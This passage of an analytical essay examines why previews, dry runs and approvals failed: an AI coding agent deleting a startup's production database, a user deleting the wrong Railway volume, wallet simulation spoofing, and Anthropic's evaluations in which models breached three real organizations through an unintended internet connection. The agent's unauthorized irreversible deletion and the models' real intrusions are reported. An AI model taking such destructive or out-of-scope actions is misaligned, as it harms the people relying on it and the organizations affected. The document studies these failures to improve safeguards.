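Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Jacobs (2026) reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the newest usable backup was three months old and that the company was rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Abdelwahab says that Railway has since recovered all of the customer's data.

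When the founder asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had assumed only the staging environment would be affected and had not verified this (quoted in Jacobs). A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model can produce a plausible account whether or not it is accurate.

If the explanation is right, a dry run that named the affected environment could have shown the agent that its assumption was wrong. Railway would have had to require the dry run, though, since an agent that skips the documentation may also skip an optional step. Checking the token again would not have stopped the deletion, because the token was valid and allowed it. The system needed to check whether anyone had authorized this particular deletion. A token limited to the staging environment would also have stopped the request if the volume belonged only to production.

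Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to requests from programs. This moves the commit point two days later, so a person who notices the deletion can still stop it, but it doesn't prevent the interruption in the meantime.

People can make the same mistake without an agent. *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum that mentions no agent, describes a customer's attempt on 13 April to resolve a conflict between two volumes. The customer sent the same kind of delete request and chose the volume with the live data. In a related thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee confirmed that such requests took effect immediately and that the recovery window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. A preview of the volume's contents might have shown the customer which one to keep. Checking the customer's authority would not have helped, because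 the customer was entitled to delete either volume.

### Wallet previews that went out of date

Cryptocurrency wallets offer dry runs to people who may have no technical training. A wallet is a program that holds the keys to a user's funds and uses them to sign transactions. Many transactions call a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, and the user usually can't tell from the request what the contract will do. The wallet therefore simulates the transaction against the blockchain's current state and shows the expected change in the user's balance before the user decides whether to sign.

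A contract's data can change between the simulation and the execution. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports that one user lost 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895, this way. A fraudulent website offered the user a payment to claim, and the wallet's preview showed that the user would receive a tiny amount. The attackers then changed the contract's data. The user signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet.

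By this account, the preview was accurate when the wallet made it. Repeating the simulation immediately before the signature would probably have revealed the loss. Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets refresh their previews, warn users about old ones, and show when the simulation ran and which block, or batch of transactions, it was based on. Scam Sniffer makes software that protects against such fraud, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the threat, and its report doesn't identify the victim.

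Even if a wallet refreshes its preview before the user signs, the result can change before the transaction executes. The blockchain executes the transactions in a block one after another, so an earlier one can change the contract's data. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of browser wallet extensions, compared simulated results with what had happened on the blockchain. It found that all ten extensions with a simulator could mislead users this way because each simulated a single transaction by itself. It recommends warning users about contracts prone to such interference. Warnings may help with known contracts, but they don't ensure that the executed result matches the preview.

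A second check of authority would not have saved the user's money, because the signature was genuine and the blockchain executed the transaction that the user had signed. To protect against this, the transaction would need a predicate guard, a condition on its outcome that the blockchain tests during execution, such as "cancel everything if my balance falls." Not every wallet or kind of transaction supports this.

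Previews can also fail even when nobody interferes between the simulation and the execution. Persson (2024), in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, lists randomness and contracts that behave differently in a simulation as causes. If a contract can detect that it is being simulated, repeating the simulation just before signing may produce the same false result.

### A simulation with a live internet connection

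The wallet's simulation changed nothing on the blockchain, but a supposed rehearsal that can reach outside systems may do harm before anyone decides whether to approve the action.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during exercises that required them to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, it was connected to the internet.

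Neither company had noticed the open connection before the evaluations. Anthropic says that careful validation of every route to the internet would have helped reveal it sooner. So before treating anything that runs in an isolated copy as harmless, the operator has to test from inside the copy that outside connections fail.

### What failed, and what the cases cannot measure

Some cases belong in more than one category.

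| What failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The wallet preview, which had gone out of date, and the PocketOS deletion, if the agent did expect it to affect only staging |
| Binding | Thirteen advisories, and the course platform, where the command covered more than the duplicates |
| Authority | Four advisories in which the approval no longer held, the Jenkins rebuild, and the PocketOS deletion, which nobody had requested |
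| Isolation | The misconfigured evaluations |

One of the five advisories in which something changed is among the thirteen classed under binding. In that case, a user approved an entry in Cursor's settings, and the command in the entry changed later. This could also be classed as a loss of authority. Santos-Grueiro classified the advisories himself, and a language model that coded 12 of them agreed with him on 11. The table omits the case of the customer who deleted the wrong volume on Railway because the post doesn't describe any preview or approval.

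Grigorev's well-documented case shows that having a plan command is not enough to protect a database from an agent that can also run the destroy command. It can't show how often agents destroy databases, because there is no count of the cleanups that went as intended.

Published cases are also a skewed sample, because people are more likely to write about a spectacular loss than about a deletion they reversed in a minute. The number of advisories alone doesn't show whether OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17 because it has more flaws, because more people have examined it, or because its maintainers publish more of what they find. An advisory also describes what a product could do, which doesn't mean that a user was harmed.

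Some failures go unnoticed even by the people they affect. Anthropic discovered its incidents only by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, after OpenAI made a similar disclosure. By the time of its report, Anthropic had contacted two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

That review counted 141,006 runs, six of which led to unauthorized access. The resulting rate applies only to exercises in which models had instructions to break into computers, not to an agent that rehearses refunds. The figure of ten out of ten in *WalletProbe* is the share of tested wallets that could show a misleading preview, not the share of previews that are wrong.
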